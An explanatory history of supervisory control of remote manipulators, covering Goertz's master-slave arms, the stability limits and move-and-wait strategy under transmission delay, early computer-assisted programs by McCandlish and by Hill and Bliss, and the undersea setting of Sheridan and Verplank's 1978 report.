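# Supervisory control and the 1978 ten-level scale of automation

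## What is a teleoperator, and what is supervisory control?

In supervisory control, a person instructs and watches a computer that runs a machine. The person occasionally gives a new instruction, corrects an old one or takes manual control, and in between the machine works by itself. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the idea in the 1960s for remote manipulators, mechanical arms that handle things their operators cannot reach.

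The term "supervisory control" is about a decade older than the ten-level scale that people often cite with it. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) used it in the title of a conference paper, *Supervisory control of manipulation*, and again that October in the engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum (1967). The practice is slightly older. By their own account, Reswick and Mergler, with their students at the Case Institute of Technology, had already built a computer-run arm that worked under an operator's supervision and let a quadriplegic handle tableware. The scale came in 1978, in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people control undersea vehicles and their arms from a distance. The report includes a table of ten ways to divide a single decision between a human and a computer.

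Thomas Sheridan, a professor of mechanical engineering at MIT, co-wrote all three of these works and later led the university's project on undersea teleoperators. His co-author William Ferrell had published experiments by 1965 on how signal delays affect an operator's work. William Verplank was developing controls for a computer-run arm at MIT in 1967. They were based at MIT's Man-Machine Systems Laboratory, which studied how people and machines carry out control tasks together.

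Control engineers also use "supervisory control" in other senses. In factories, pipelines and power grids, supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems collect readings from many sites and send commands back from a control room. In the theory of discrete-event systems, which deals with processes that jump from one state to another, the supervisor is an automatic controller that blocks certain events so that the process meets its specification. In Ferrell and Sheridan's line of research, which includes the 1978 table, the supervisor is a person.

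### Arms for hot cells

The arms that MIT put under computer control came out of nuclear research. A hot cell is a shielded room for radioactive material, and workers stay outside it. At Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, Raymond Goertz spent years working on machines that could handle the material for them.

In *Human Factors in Design of Remote-Handling Equipment*, Goertz started from the six independent ways a free object can move. It can shift along three directions in space and turn about three axes. Engineers call each of these motions a degree of freedom. An arm needs all six to put an object anywhere within reach at any angle, plus a seventh motion to grip. The human arm has many more, but Goertz regarded the extra ones as redundant, except those of the fingers.

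In the late 1940s Argonne built an electric arm with a separate switch for each motion. The designers arranged the switches so that each one moved in the same direction as the motion it caused. This worked well for moving the tongs from place to place but poorly for rotating them. If the operator swung the tongs round to the opposite side, the switch for twisting the wrist acted in reverse. Operators worked slowly, by trial and error.

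In Goertz's remedy, the operator moves a "master" arm outside the cell, and a "slave" arm inside copies every motion. *Master-Slave Manipulator*, an Argonne report, describes tongs that follow the master handle exactly, and claims that the device is the first complete master-slave manipulator known to exist. Ferrell and Sheridan's IEEE Spectrum article puts the start of the Argonne series in the early 1940s, but Sheridan's *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* puts it at about 1945. Later dates look more likely, because *Telerobotics*, by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues, places the switch-operated arms before the master-slave pairs, and Goertz dated his switch-operated arm to the late 1940s.

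The early master-slave arms copied positions and also carried forces in both directions through their mechanical links, so when the slave pushed against something, the operator felt the push at the master. Goertz called this property bilateral and thought it essential because, as he described it, manipulation is "a series of collisions with motions and forces mixed in". An arm without this property cannot yield on contact and hits hard, and he worried that it might puncture the skin of an aircraft or a spacecraft during servicing.

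Goertz estimated that a master-slave arm was about ten times as fast as a switch-operated one for most laboratory jobs within its strength and reach. It was still slower than a bare hand. When the Aerospace Medical Laboratory timed Argonne's Model 8, a master-slave arm, jobs took six to ten times as long as by hand. Goertz called that figure optimistic because the testers had picked only jobs that the arm could do.

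A mechanical linkage keeps the operator at the wall of the cell, so Goertz's group replaced it with pairs of electric motors, one at each arm, wired so that turning either one turned the other and the operator still felt the load. Now only a cable had to join the two arms, and closed-circuit television let the operator work out of sight of the task, so the distance could be, as Sheridan puts it, arbitrary. But Goertz, Grimson and colleagues (1968) named viewing as the main limit on how far apart the master and slave arms could be, and recommended a television camera that turns with the operator's head. Operators had no trouble when the slave arm was higher, lower or farther to one side than the master, but once the arms' directions of motion were about 30 degrees out of line, the work took considerably longer, and operators made the wrong movement first and then corrected it.

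### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, a system acts, measures the result and uses the measurement to adjust its next action. Goertz's electrical arms contain one loop inside another. In the inner loop, motors drive the master and slave back together whenever their positions differ. The outer loop runs through the operator, who might see on the screen that the tongs have stopped short of a flask and push the master a little farther.

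A movement is closed-loop if feedback corrects it on the way, and open-loop if it runs to its end without correction. Brooks and Sheridan (1979), in *Superman*, illustrate the difference with a dark living room. The switch by the door is always in the same place, so a person can reach for it without looking. Somebody may have moved the lamp on the end table, so the person has to find it by sight or touch before turning it on. Even the reach for the wall switch is rarely open-loop all the way, because most people correct small errors of memory by touch.

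Open-loop movement therefore depends on knowledge, some of which feedback can replace. Ferrell and Sheridan point out in IEEE Spectrum that to touch an object gently, an arm needs either the object's quite exact position or a sense of touch that registers the contact. With good feedback, an approximate position is enough. When feedback is delayed, as it is over a link to the moon, the operator has to make more of each movement without it.

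### Direct and supervisory control of a valve

A teleoperator is a machine that a person controls from a distance and that has sensors and actuators (motors or other devices that produce motion). The actuators may drive a vehicle, work an arm, or both. Sheridan later gave a narrower definition, which requires artificial sensors, arms and hands, a vehicle to carry them, and communication channels to and from the operator. Under both definitions, the machine is a teleoperator however the person controls it, so it may switch between direct and supervisory control.

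In direct control, also called manual control, the machine continuously follows the operator's movements or rate commands. A rate command sets a speed. For example, the farther the operator pushes a joystick, the faster the arm moves. In supervisory control, the machine has its own computer, which can make decisions and control the motion for short periods under restricted conditions. The operator monitors the machine from a distance and intermittently reprograms it or operates it directly.

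Suppose an operator has to close a valve on an undersea wellhead, and the handle needs several turns. Under direct control, he watches a television picture and moves a master arm. He grips the handle with the remote arm's jaws, turns his wrist as far as it will go, opens the jaws, turns his wrist back, and repeats this until the handle stops. Because each motion of the remote arm matches one of his own, the valve stops turning if he looks away to answer a question.

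Under supervisory control, the operator might still steer the jaws to the handle himself. He can then give the computer at the arm a set of instructions: grip with a certain force, turn by a certain angle, release, swing back, and repeat until the handle's resistance exceeds a set limit. The computer reads the force sensor, compares the reading with the limit and starts the next motion. The operator watches the handle turn and can stop it. While the instructions are running, the outer feedback loop closes at the wellhead instead of running through his eyes and hand as it did before.

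Opening or shutting a valve suits this division of labour. Brooks and Sheridan class it as a "relative" task, because the hand's positions always keep the same relation to one another. The starting point, however, depends on where the vehicle has come to rest. A programmer can store the turning motion in advance, but the starting point has to be found once the vehicle is in place. A person with a television screen could find it at once. In 1979 Brooks and Sheridan thought computer vision too complicated, unreliable and expensive to do so, and expected that to remain true for many years.

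In direct control, Brooks and Sheridan explain, the operator's signals go straight to the manipulator and the sensor readings come straight back. In supervisory control, the operator usually sends a short coded instruction that covers a good deal of work. A computer on the operator's side passes it to a second computer beside the machine, and the second computer sends back only what the operator needs to know.

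The machine still needs a supervisor. If the valve handle snaps off, the stored program contains no step for it, and the arm may keep turning the broken stub until the supervisor steps in. Ferrell and Sheridan distinguished supervised machines from independent robots in IEEE Spectrum. An independent robot has to cope with nearly every contingency alone, whereas a supervised machine relies on its operator to set the next goal and to make up for its limited ability to make decisions. Both need some machine intelligence, but the supervised machine can work with less because a person stays available. Sheridan criticized engineers who treated the matter as a contest between humans and robots, a framing he called "simplistic, unproductive and self-defeating".

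Sheridan notes that the subordinate machine also need not be remote from its supervisor. A person exercises supervisory control when they program a mechanical arm across the room, watch it and correct it.

### Sharing and trading

Once a computer can do part of the job, the operator can share control with it or trade control. When they share control, the operator and the computer work on the same task at the same time. The operator trades control by giving the computer full control of the task, or of part of it, and may take it back later.

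The operator at the wellhead shares control with the computer if he turns the handle himself while the computer keeps the grip force steady. The computer may relieve him by taking over something that would tire or distract him, or extend his abilities by letting him do what he could not do unaided. As an example of extension, Niemeyer and colleagues describe proposals for a surgical robot that adds the motion of a beating heart to the surgeon's commands, so that the surgeon can operate as if the heart were still.

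The operator trades control if he sets the jaws on the handle and then leaves the turning to the computer. If the valve jams, he takes control back, works the handle loose by hand and may then return the job to the computer. The roles can also be reversed, with the operator doing the work and the computer ready to take over if he fails.

Niemeyer and colleagues later treated "shared control" as a separate category, between direct control and supervisory control on a spectrum, though they added that working systems often contain parts of all three. The MIT group had instead treated sharing and trading as two relationships that a supervisor can have with the computer, and one supervisor may use both in a single job.

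Trading control, unlike sharing it, leaves the two arms in different positions. While the computer turns the valve, the slave arm moves and the master arm stays where the operator left it. If the slave followed the master as soon as the operator took hold again, it would jerk away from the valve handle. Niemeyer and colleagues list three ways to reconnect the arms. The system can first drive one arm to the position of the other, wait for the operator to move one arm to match, or connect the arms as they stand and preserve the offset between them.

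## What does a time delay do to remote manipulation?

An operator who controls an arm by television can correct each motion when the picture shows the arm's current position. If the arm is on the moon, a radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way, so the operator sees the effect of a movement roughly 2.6 seconds after making it. Relays lengthen the delay, and Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, put the round trip through a synchronous relay satellite at five to six seconds.

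NASA was funding research on this lag before the MIT group published on it. At Stanford, Adams (1961), in *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag*, had people follow a moving target with a lag between their control movements and the result. Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, later studied 30 subjects driving a vehicle at two to five miles an hour with their commands delayed by 2.6 seconds. At five miles an hour, a vehicle travels nearly six metres before the driver sees the effect of turning the wheel.

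### Why continuous correction fails

Suppose an operator pours a liquid with a remote arm and lifts the master when the picture shows the right amount. The arm keeps pouring for the full length of the delay, as Paul, Funda and colleagues (1991) point out in *Model Based Teleoperation to Eliminate Feedback Delay*. The arm also keeps moving after the operator sees it touch an object and stops moving the master, which may damage the object or the arm.

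One might expect the operator to put such errors right by steering back. But if he corrects continuously, the corrections themselves arrive late, and they can make the error grow. Control theory has a simple equation for this:

dx/dt = −K · x(t − τ)

Here x is the distance between the remote hand and its target, t is time, and dx/dt is the hand's velocity. The round-trip delay is τ (tau), so the operator sees x(t − τ), the distance τ seconds ago. K is the gain, the speed he commands for each unit of distance he sees. With a K of 1 per second, he drives the hand at one centimetre per second for every centimetre of distance he sees. The minus sign means he drives the hand towards the target.

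Without a delay, any positive K brings the hand to the target, and a larger K does so faster. With a delay of τ seconds, the hand settles only if K times τ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. For a delay of 2.6 seconds, K must be less than about 0.6 per second.

If K is 1 per second, which is above the cap, and the hand starts at rest 10 centimetres from its target, the operator sees 10 centimetres of error for the first 2.6 seconds. He drives the hand at 10 centimetres per second throughout, so after those 2.6 seconds it is 16 centimetres past the target. He does not see it reach the target until 3.6 seconds, when it is actually 21 centimetres past. He then drives back from an error about twice as large as the first, and the next overshoot is larger still.

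The value π/2 comes from the borderline case, in which the hand swings back and forth forever and the swings neither grow nor shrink. The picture then lags the hand by exactly a quarter of a cycle, or π/2 radians. Whenever the hand crosses the target, the operator still sees it at its farthest point from the target, and so drives it through at full speed. With the lunar delay, each complete back-and-forth swing lasts 10.4 seconds.

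A K just under the cap is not much use either, because the hand overshoots many times before it settles. To avoid any overshoot, K times τ must be at most about 0.37, which for the moon means a K of 0.14 per second. The operator would have to start a 10-centimetre movement at 1.4 centimetres per second and slow down as he got closer.

The equation leaves out a good deal, including the operator's reaction time, which adds to τ and tightens the limit. Only the total delay affects the result, not how it is split between the outgoing command and the returning picture, so experimenters could insert the delay wherever their equipment made it easiest.

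### The move-and-wait strategy

The stability limit applies only to an operator who keeps correcting. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) gave subjects the simple task of picking up a small block with a servo-driven pair of fingers that could grasp and move in two directions. Subjects worked with no delay or with delays of 1.0, 2.1 and 3.2 seconds, and had a clear view of the remote fingers but not of the master. Ferrell (1965) later studied both simple and complex tasks in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*.

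Most of Ferrell's operators discovered the same method on their own, now called the move-and-wait strategy. An operator judges how far the hand has to go, makes that movement without feedback, and then holds still until the delayed picture shows where the hand has stopped. He makes a second, smaller movement to remove the remaining error, waits again, and repeats this until the hand is close enough to grasp. Each movement is open-loop, and the operator closes the loop only during the pauses, when nothing is moving and a delayed picture is still accurate.

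The method depends on a target that stays still, as a block on a table does. The target in Adams's tracking task moved all the time, so anyone who paused to wait for the picture would have fallen behind. This may be partly why some people had supposed that a delay would make remote manipulation impossible. McCandlish (1966), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, credits Ferrell with showing that it is possible despite a delay.

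Ferrell's operators controlled the position of the fingers. McCandlish, an MIT master's student, wanted to know whether people would also move and wait if their controls set the speed. He simulated a pair of fingers, a block and a hole on the screen of a PDP-1 computer, and three friends spent several hundred hours as subjects. His results also supported the view that delay does not rule out manipulation. Showing the scene only intermittently did not seem to hurt performance, and he suggested that a low-capacity link might be enough. This fits the move-and-wait strategy, because an operator using it needs a good picture only at the end of each wait.

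People begin to change their behaviour at delays much shorter than the lunar one. In a study of mobile robots, *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), the first statistically significant losses of speed and accuracy came between delays of 200 and 300 milliseconds. The participants drove more slowly to keep control, in effect lowering K. At the same two delays, many participants in a telesurgery experiment, *Quantifying the effects of delays on telerobotic surgical operability*, switched to alternating between moving and waiting. These results are roughly what we would expect from the stability limit. A delay of 0.3 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds together limit K to about 3 per second, so a person who corrects faster than that has to slow down or pause.

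Practice may not help much with continuous control under a delay. *High-Level Teleoperation System for Aerial Exploration of Indoor Environments* cites work by Held and colleagues, who found that people essentially cannot adapt their movements to a delay of even 0.3 seconds and no longer experience the machine's movements as their own.

### Predicting the completion time

Waiting is slow, but it is regular, and that makes the total time predictable. *A Brief Survey of Telerobotic Time Delay Mitigation* gives the model in a form taken from Hokayem and Spong:

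t(I) = t_r + Σ(t_mi + t_wi) + (t_r + t_d) · N(I) + t_g + t_d

I is an index of the task's difficulty, and N(I) is the number of movements a task of that difficulty requires. The operator's reaction time is t_r, and the delay is t_d. The sum runs over all the movements, where t_mi is the duration of each movement and t_wi is the waiting time after it. The delay has its own term, so t_wi must be waiting time beyond the delay. The time to grasp the object is t_g, and the last t_d presumably covers the wait to see that the grasp has worked.

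Moving and grasping take time whether or not there is a delay. If t₀ stands for the time that the whole task takes without one, the model becomes easier to read:

completion time = t₀ + N · (t_r + t_d) + t_d

Suppose a task takes 6 seconds without delay and needs five waits. With a delay of 2.6 seconds and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the value that Sheridan and Ferrell used, the five waits add 5 × 2.8 = 14 seconds and the final check adds 2.6, for a total of 22.6 seconds. Doubling the delay to 5.2 seconds raises the total to 38.2 seconds. If the delay stays at 2.6 seconds but the task needs ten waits, the total is 36.6 seconds.

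The formula suits only delays long enough to make people stop and wait. At zero delay, it still adds one reaction time per movement, although operators ordinarily correct their movements as they go, without pausing.

In 1963 Sheridan and Ferrell claimed only that completion time with a delay could be predicted "under certain circumstances" from measurements that did not depend on the delay. Two years later Ferrell modified the method and reported accurate predictions. He used the delay and two measurements from trials without it, the completion time and the number of open-loop moves. Predicting the delayed times this way tested the model more strictly than fitting a curve to them afterwards would have.

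*Models of the effect of teleoperation transmission delay on robot movement time* (Hoffmann and Drury, 2019) reports that Scholcover and Gillan (2018) later found the same straight-line relation between delay and time when people steered a simple robot through a complex tracking task.

### How difficulty sets the number of waits

Ferrell measured difficulty with an index, the logarithm of the ratio of movement distance to the error allowed at the end. A long movement to a small target has a high index. According to Black, both the number of waits and the completion time increased linearly with this index.

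A simplified example shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose every open-loop movement misses by a quarter of the distance attempted. A hand that starts 32 centimetres away is 8 centimetres off after one movement, 2 centimetres off after two, and half a centimetre off after three. If the task allows half a centimetre of error, three movements are enough, and a task with a quarter of that tolerance needs only one more. Each movement divides the remaining error by four, so the number of movements grows with the logarithm of the ratio of starting distance to tolerance. Real movements do not miss by a fixed fraction, and Ferrell instead used a simple statistical model, which agreed with the number of moves he counted for positioning in one dimension.

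Each extra movement adds a full delay, so precise work takes longer. McCandlish thought the total time might be intolerable when the delay was long and the task complex. A computer at the arm would remove many of the waits by making the small corrections itself.

### Six degrees of freedom

Ferrell's device could move in two directions and grasp. It was not obvious that people could move and wait with a full-sized arm, because they could also make errors in its height and its three angles of rotation. Black, a master's student of Sheridan's, tested this with an Argonne E-2, an electrical master-slave arm with six degrees of freedom. He switched off its force feedback.

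Black used video tape to delay the camera's picture. The tape ran through one recorder, which stored the picture, and then through a second, which played it back. With the two heads 26.25 inches apart and the tape moving at 7.5 inches per second, the picture reached the operator 3.5 seconds late. The arm was hidden behind black drapes, and white noise in the operator's earphones covered the whine of its motors.

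Three students who had never used a manipulator practised for an hour and a half on each of three days. They then stacked one block on another, moved a peg from one hole to another, and placed a plate with a hole in it over an upright peg. Each task had an easy and a hard version. In the hard version of the peg task, a half-inch peg went into a hole only an eighth of an inch wider. Black varied the starting positions so that nobody could memorize the movements. Each student did every version ten times with the delay and ten times without, for a total of 360 trials.

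All three students moved and waited, as did the people in Black's preliminary tests. Black had not told them about the strategy, and they did not know the earlier studies. Their movements were too large in every direction at first but improved with practice. They moved in several degrees of freedom at once, rather than correcting one at a time, and Black thought it would have been hard to train them to do otherwise.

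The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay as without. Black called this factor a coincidence of his 3.5-second delay, and a different delay would have given a different factor. More generally, average completion time rose in a nearly straight line with the average number of waits, as it had for Ferrell. Each wait added slightly more than 3.5 seconds, as the model predicts if a reaction time follows every delay.

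Black also timed the parts of each task separately. With the delay, carrying the object took up a smaller share of the total time and placing it took up a larger share. People could carry an object across the table in one big movement, but they lined it up in many small ones, waiting after each one.

Black's evidence on whether delay magnifies small differences in precision is mixed. Without delay, the size of the hole in the plate made no clear difference to the time needed to place it. With delay, the smaller hole took significantly longer. Black concluded from this that delay does magnify such differences, but the peg task showed the opposite. There, the effect of hole size was very strong without delay and much weaker, statistically, with it. He suspected that the television picture was the cause because it gave little sense of depth. Students often lowered the peg in front of the hole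 or behind it, however wide the hole was. Without delay, they had learned to judge depth by wiggling the peg around its final position and watching the result, which was impossible with a picture 3.5 seconds old.

Waiting was also physically hard. The students had to hold the master arm still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and they drifted. Even breathing could move the arm enough to spoil a precise alignment. Black recommended a brake that the operator could work with his fingertips, and thought it was more important for longer delays.

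### Delayed force feedback

With the force feedback off, Black's students sometimes pressed the jaws so hard against the table that the arm could move only upwards. They could not feel this and might waste several cycles of moving and waiting before they noticed. Force feedback would have warned them, and Goertz had thought it essential even without a delay. But Ferrell had shown in *Delayed Force Feedback* (1966) that force feedback makes the arm unstable when there is a delay.

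Sheridan later wrote that both theory and experiment show that delayed force feedback does not work if it goes continuously to the hand that gives the commands. Suppose an operator pushes a remote hand against a wall on the moon. He feels nothing for 2.6 seconds, and then the master pushes back. His hand gives way a little, and because the remote hand follows the master's position, it backs away from the wall. After another 2.6 seconds the force disappears. His hand, still braced against it, lurches forward and sends the remote hand into the wall again.

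An operator can keep still while looking at a delayed picture, but a delayed force moves the operator's hand directly, and that movement becomes a new command. The force therefore keeps the control loop closed during pauses that should open it.

There are ways around this. Black proposed showing the force on a display, so the operator would see it instead of feeling it. Sheridan suggested feeding back only sudden or large forces, and only briefly. The system would reduce or cut off the operator's commands during the feedback, then return the master to where it had been when the force began.

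Continuous force feedback later proved possible too, with a controller designed for the delay. On 22 November 1999, a Japanese team on the ground operated a robot arm on the satellite ETS-VII with a round-trip delay of about seven seconds. Imaida, Yokokohji and colleagues (2004) report in *Ground–Space Bilateral Teleoperation of ETS-VII Robot Arm by Direct Bilateral Coupling* that the system stayed stable while operators traced a slope and put a peg into a hole.

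## How did a remote computer get round the delay?

An operator can work remotely by moving and waiting, but every small correction takes a full signal round trip. In their IEEE Spectrum article *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) proposed putting a computer beside the arm to make limited decisions while a person supervised it from home base.

Under direct control, the operator specifies a movement in each message, such as two centimetres to the left. Under supervisory control, the operator can instead set a subgoal, an intermediate stage of the job, such as having the block firmly in the jaws. The computer at the arm works out the movements and monitors the sensors until the readings show that the arm has reached the subgoal. The operator then sets the next one.

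The fine corrections now run through a loop a few metres long, so the trip to the moon no longer limits their speed. The operator still waits out the delay, but only once for each subgoal. The task in the earlier example needs 6 seconds without delay and 22.6 seconds with five waits at the lunar delay. If the operator makes one large movement, checks where the hand has stopped and leaves the rest to the computer, only one wait and the final check remain, and the total falls to 6 + 2.8 + 2.6 = 11.4 seconds. This assumes that the computer works as fast as a person on the spot would, and early programs often did not.

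Ferrell and Sheridan had a second reason for the remote computer, which applies even without a delay. As Sheridan later summarized it, avoiding collisions and holding on to grasped objects sometimes takes a quicker reaction than a distant operator can provide. If a flask slips out of the jaws on earth and the operator needs 0.2 seconds to react, the flask falls about 20 centimetres in that time. A computer that reads a touch sensor 60 times a second can detect the slip before the flask has fallen two millimetres, though the jaws still need time to close. An arm moving at 30 centimetres per second travels 6 centimetres in the 0.2 seconds the operator needs to react to an obstacle.

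Computers could already control an arm by touch. Ernst's 1961 MIT thesis described a computer-controlled hand that stacked blocks and put them into a box, and searched for the box if somebody moved it. It was not yet known whether a person who could call on such abilities would work better than one who controlled every movement.

### McCandlish's three automatic programs

McCandlish had begun to test this before the IEEE Spectrum article came out. He finished his thesis, on a topic Sheridan had suggested, in June 1966. His operators used two knobs to set the speed of simulated fingers and had to put a block into a hole. They tended to steer continuously at first, but after some runs with a noticeable delay they switched to moving and then waiting.

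For the test of supervisory control, McCandlish added three programs that an operator could start with a switch. The job was simple enough to automate completely, but then the operator would have had nothing to do, so he automated only the three operations that needed the most precise control.

- **Grasp and lift** closed the fingers, used touch sensors on their inner faces to adjust their position, and raised the block.
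- **Lower and search** lowered the block until it touched the ground and recorded the height. It then lifted the block, moved it a step to the right and lowered it again, until the block went below the recorded height and so had to be over the hole.
- **Lower and release** set the block down and opened the fingers until they were clear of it.

While a program ran, the simulated machine ignored the operator's knobs. The program returned control to him when it finished or when he switched it off, which he could do at any time. The operator therefore traded control with the computer several times in each run. He still had to bring the fingers to the block and carry the block towards the hole himself.

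McCandlish counted every change to a knob or switch as a command and used the count to measure how much attention the task required. Two graduate students, D.B. and K.C., did the task with no delay and with a delay of 12.8 seconds, about five times the lunar delay. McCandlish told them to use as few commands as possible and avoid errors. He said he would time them but that they should not try to be quick.

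The hole was only 0.07 inches wider than the block. A run failed if the fingers touched the ground or gripped the block too hard. Doing the task by hand at 12.8 seconds was hard enough that visitors once applauded D.B. for completing a run. The averages for successful runs were as follows.

| Delay | Programs | Time, D.B. | Time, K.C. | Commands, D.B. | Commands, K.C. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 90.4 s | 90.7 s | 20.0 | 22.0 |
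| None | All three | 139.5 s | 128.5 s | 18.7 | 17.1 |
| 12.8 s | None | 260.0 s | 230.4 s | 32.2 | 24.2 |
| 12.8 s | All three | 207.3 s | 286.1 s | 20.5 | 16.4 |

With the long delay, both students used about a third fewer commands when they had the programs. They found the task much easier and seemed less strained. D.B. objected when McCandlish asked him to work without the programs again.

The programs did not reliably save time. At the long delay, K.C. took almost a minute longer with them and D.B. took almost a minute less. But when D.B. later repeated the task by hand, he averaged 210.2 seconds, nearly the same as with the programs, so his improvement may have come from practice. The operators still waited, though with less to watch for and judge, whereas McCandlish had expected the programs to remove many of the waits. He had told the operators not to hurry, so the times are weaker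 evidence than the command counts.

Without a delay, the programs made the task about 50 per cent slower. This irritated the students, who saw no use for them there. Most of the extra time came from the grasp and lift program. When McCandlish removed it and kept the other two, both students averaged about 104 seconds. Yet grasp and lift also saved D.B. the most commands at the long delay. He needed about 10 commands to pick up the block when he used the program and about 16 when he didn't.

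These results are only weak evidence against Ferrell and Sheridan's second reason. McCandlish listed "nonslippery" objects among the ways his simulation differed from real work, so it could not test whether a local computer would catch a slipping block. The fingers also moved in only two dimensions, and there were only two subjects.

At the long delay, D.B. failed five times while completing ten runs with all three programs, and K.C. failed six times while completing eleven. McCandlish found no significant difference between these error rates and those for manual work. In the first trials, the programs had been slightly unreliable, and the students had assumed they only needed to press switches. They still had to judge distances and durations, though less precisely than in manual work. McCandlish concluded that supervisory control took more training than direct control.

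### What the remote machine still lacked

McCandlish's switches let an operator choose from only three long programs. He thought that a supervisor would ideally have a language rich enough to give complex instructions, and that the machine should either carry out each instruction or prompt the supervisor for another. But he noted that the operator would have to arrange his thoughts to fit the language, and quoted another writer's argument that this takes more work as the language comes closer to ordinary speech. For the next version he suggested replacing the three programs with a larger set of simple steps, which the operator could put in order and send to the machine.

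To choose those steps itself, the machine would also need a model of the task. In his MIT doctoral thesis, *State Space Models of Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Whitney (1968) proposed that a computer keep such a model to help the operator. The model describes the task as a set of states, each an arrangement of the hand and the objects around it. A command such as "grasp" or "push" changes one state into another and carries a certain penalty. The operator specifies the state he wants, and the computer looks for the series of commands that reaches it with the lowest total penalty.

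Suppose a hand and a block can each be at one of three places in a row. The block is at the left end, the hand is at the right, and the operator wants the block at the right. If each one-place move, grasp and release counts as one unit, the hand can move left twice, grasp the block, carry it right twice and release it, for a total of six units. This example has only 12 states, nine with the hand empty and three with the hand holding the block, but the number grows quickly. With ten positions along each of three directions, a hand and two objects have a thousand possible places each, which makes a billion combinations without counting the hand's orientation.

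In a conference paper of the same title, Whitney (1969) claimed that the method could avoid obstacles, take in new sensor data and remember the results of earlier tasks. He presented the paper at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, where Sheridan and Ferrell (1969) also presented *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators*.

A model is only useful while it matches the scene, so the machine also needs a way to detect that a step has failed. McCandlish's search program, for example, moved the block only to the right and stopped only when it found a hole. If an operator had started it on the wrong side of the hole, it would presumably have kept going until he switched it off. McCandlish's operators seem to have been aware of the risk, because they wanted occasional pictures while a program ran to confirm that it was doing what they intended. With a 12.8-second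 delay, the operator would learn of a mistake late, and the machine would keep making it in the meantime.

### Hill and Bliss's three levels

*A Computer Assisted Teleoperator Control Station With Tactile Feedback*, by Hill and Bliss of the Stanford Research Institute in California, described a system that addressed part of each of the three problems. Hill and Bliss (1971) gave a fuller account in a report to NASA, *Tactile Perception Studies Related to Teleoperator Systems*. They used a real arm with seven joints, but one small computer simulated both the operator's station and the remote station. The parts of the program for the two stations could exchange information only through a third part, which delayed it.

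The operator could choose among three levels, which Hill and Bliss called increasingly automatic:

1. At the manual level, the operator moved the arm with a brace worn on his own arm or with a set of knobs.
2. At the automatic level, he typed two characters. The first selected a test and the second an action for the remote station to carry out if the arm passed the test. One such instruction meant "if the thumb sensor is closed, open the jaws". With six tests and 17 actions, there were 102 possible instructions.
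3. At the programmed level, he typed the name of a stored program, which could contain a long list of these instructions.

Even a short list of instructions reduced the waiting. An operator could use one transmission to tell the arm to stop when its fingertip touched something and then open its jaws. Sending each step separately and waiting for the result would have taken three transmissions. The operator could also interrupt a stored program by sending a new instruction, though that instruction was delayed too.

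Hill and Bliss developed a language called ARM for writing the programs. Unlike two earlier languages (one developed by Ernst, and MANTRAN, which Sheridan had reported on), ARM let the operator combine typed instructions with his own movements. He could move the arm to a position and store that position for the program to use, instead of having to describe it in words or numbers.

The main example was a program that unscrewed a nut. The operator first moved the arm to the place where it should drop the nut, then to a test position an inch or two directly behind the nut, and stored both positions. He then grasped the nut with the arm and started the program. After each half-turn, the arm pulled gently towards the test position. If it could not reach that position, the nut was still attached, and the arm went back for another half-turn. If it could, it carried the nut to the drop position and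 released it, and a bell rang. The remote computer could tell from the arm's position whether the nut was free, without sending a picture back and waiting for the operator to judge.

Hill and Bliss timed a version of this program that used full turns. The arm had to remove a nut from a 16-millimetre bolt and drop it into a small container about 40 centimetres away. One subject did the task both by hand and with the program, each with no delay and with a delay of 2.6 seconds. He repeated each combination once. The program was faster in both conditions, and with the delay it cut the time by a factor of more than five. The program's times included the operator's work in setting the positions. However, the test had only one subject, whose initials, JH, suggest that he was Hill.

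The program saved much more time here than McCandlish's had. The nut needed five or six turns, and by hand the operator had to grip, twist, release and swing back for each one, with a chance of waiting after every movement. The program did all of this after one command. McCandlish's programs covered only short parts of the task, and the operator waited before and after each one. The comparison is rough because the arms, tasks and instructions differed, but it suggests that a remote computer saves the most time when one instruction replaces a long, repetitive series of movements.

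### A forerunner of the 1978 table?

Hill and Bliss graded automation in ordered levels seven years before Sheridan and Verplank's table, so the table was not the first such scale for teleoperators. Hill and Bliss cited Sheridan's account of MANTRAN, and Sheridan may well have known their work too, because both groups published at the same series of conferences on manual control. Ferrell and Sheridan presented *Supervisory control of manipulation*, a separate paper from their IEEE Spectrum article, at the third conference in 1967, and Hill and Bliss presented their paper at the seventh.

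This makes influence possible but does not prove it. The two scales also measure different things. Hill and Bliss's levels describe how much work one command sets in motion, from a single movement to a whole program. At every level, the person chooses the task and tells the machine to begin. The 1978 table describes how the person and the computer share the decision, and at some levels the computer can act without waiting for a command.

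## Why did the 1978 report deal with undersea work?

The Office of Naval Research, which funds science for the US Navy, sponsored Sheridan and Verplank's report, so undersea work was its subject from the start. The subject also suited the MIT group's earlier research. An undersea vehicle without a cable communicates by sound, which travels so slowly that the operator can face a delay as long as when controlling a vehicle on the moon. A sound link also carries far fewer pictures than a radio link from the moon.

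### Divers and their rivals

Most of the demand for undersea work came from the oil industry. *Development of an Underwater Manipulator for Use on a Free-Swimming Unmanned Submersible* (Bosse and Heckman, 1980) reported about 7,000 miles of pipeline in US waters and more than 3,000 structures in the Gulf of Mexico alone. All the structures needed routine inspection and repair. Divers using advanced methods could reach about 1,000 feet, but oil companies might soon have to work at 3,000 feet or more.

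Pressure makes deep diving slow and expensive. It forces gas from the breathing mixture into the diver's body, and if he comes up too fast, the gas forms bubbles in his blood. Sofyanos and Sheridan (1980), in *An Assessment of Undersea Teleoperators*, describe two ways to work deep. In a bounce dive, the diver goes down and up quickly to limit how much gas he absorbs. In saturation diving, he lives at the pressure of the work site between dives. Once his body can absorb no more gas, a longer stay doesn't add to his decompression time. Decompression then takes an hour for every six feet of depth, so a diver living at the pressure of 600 feet needs 100 hours.

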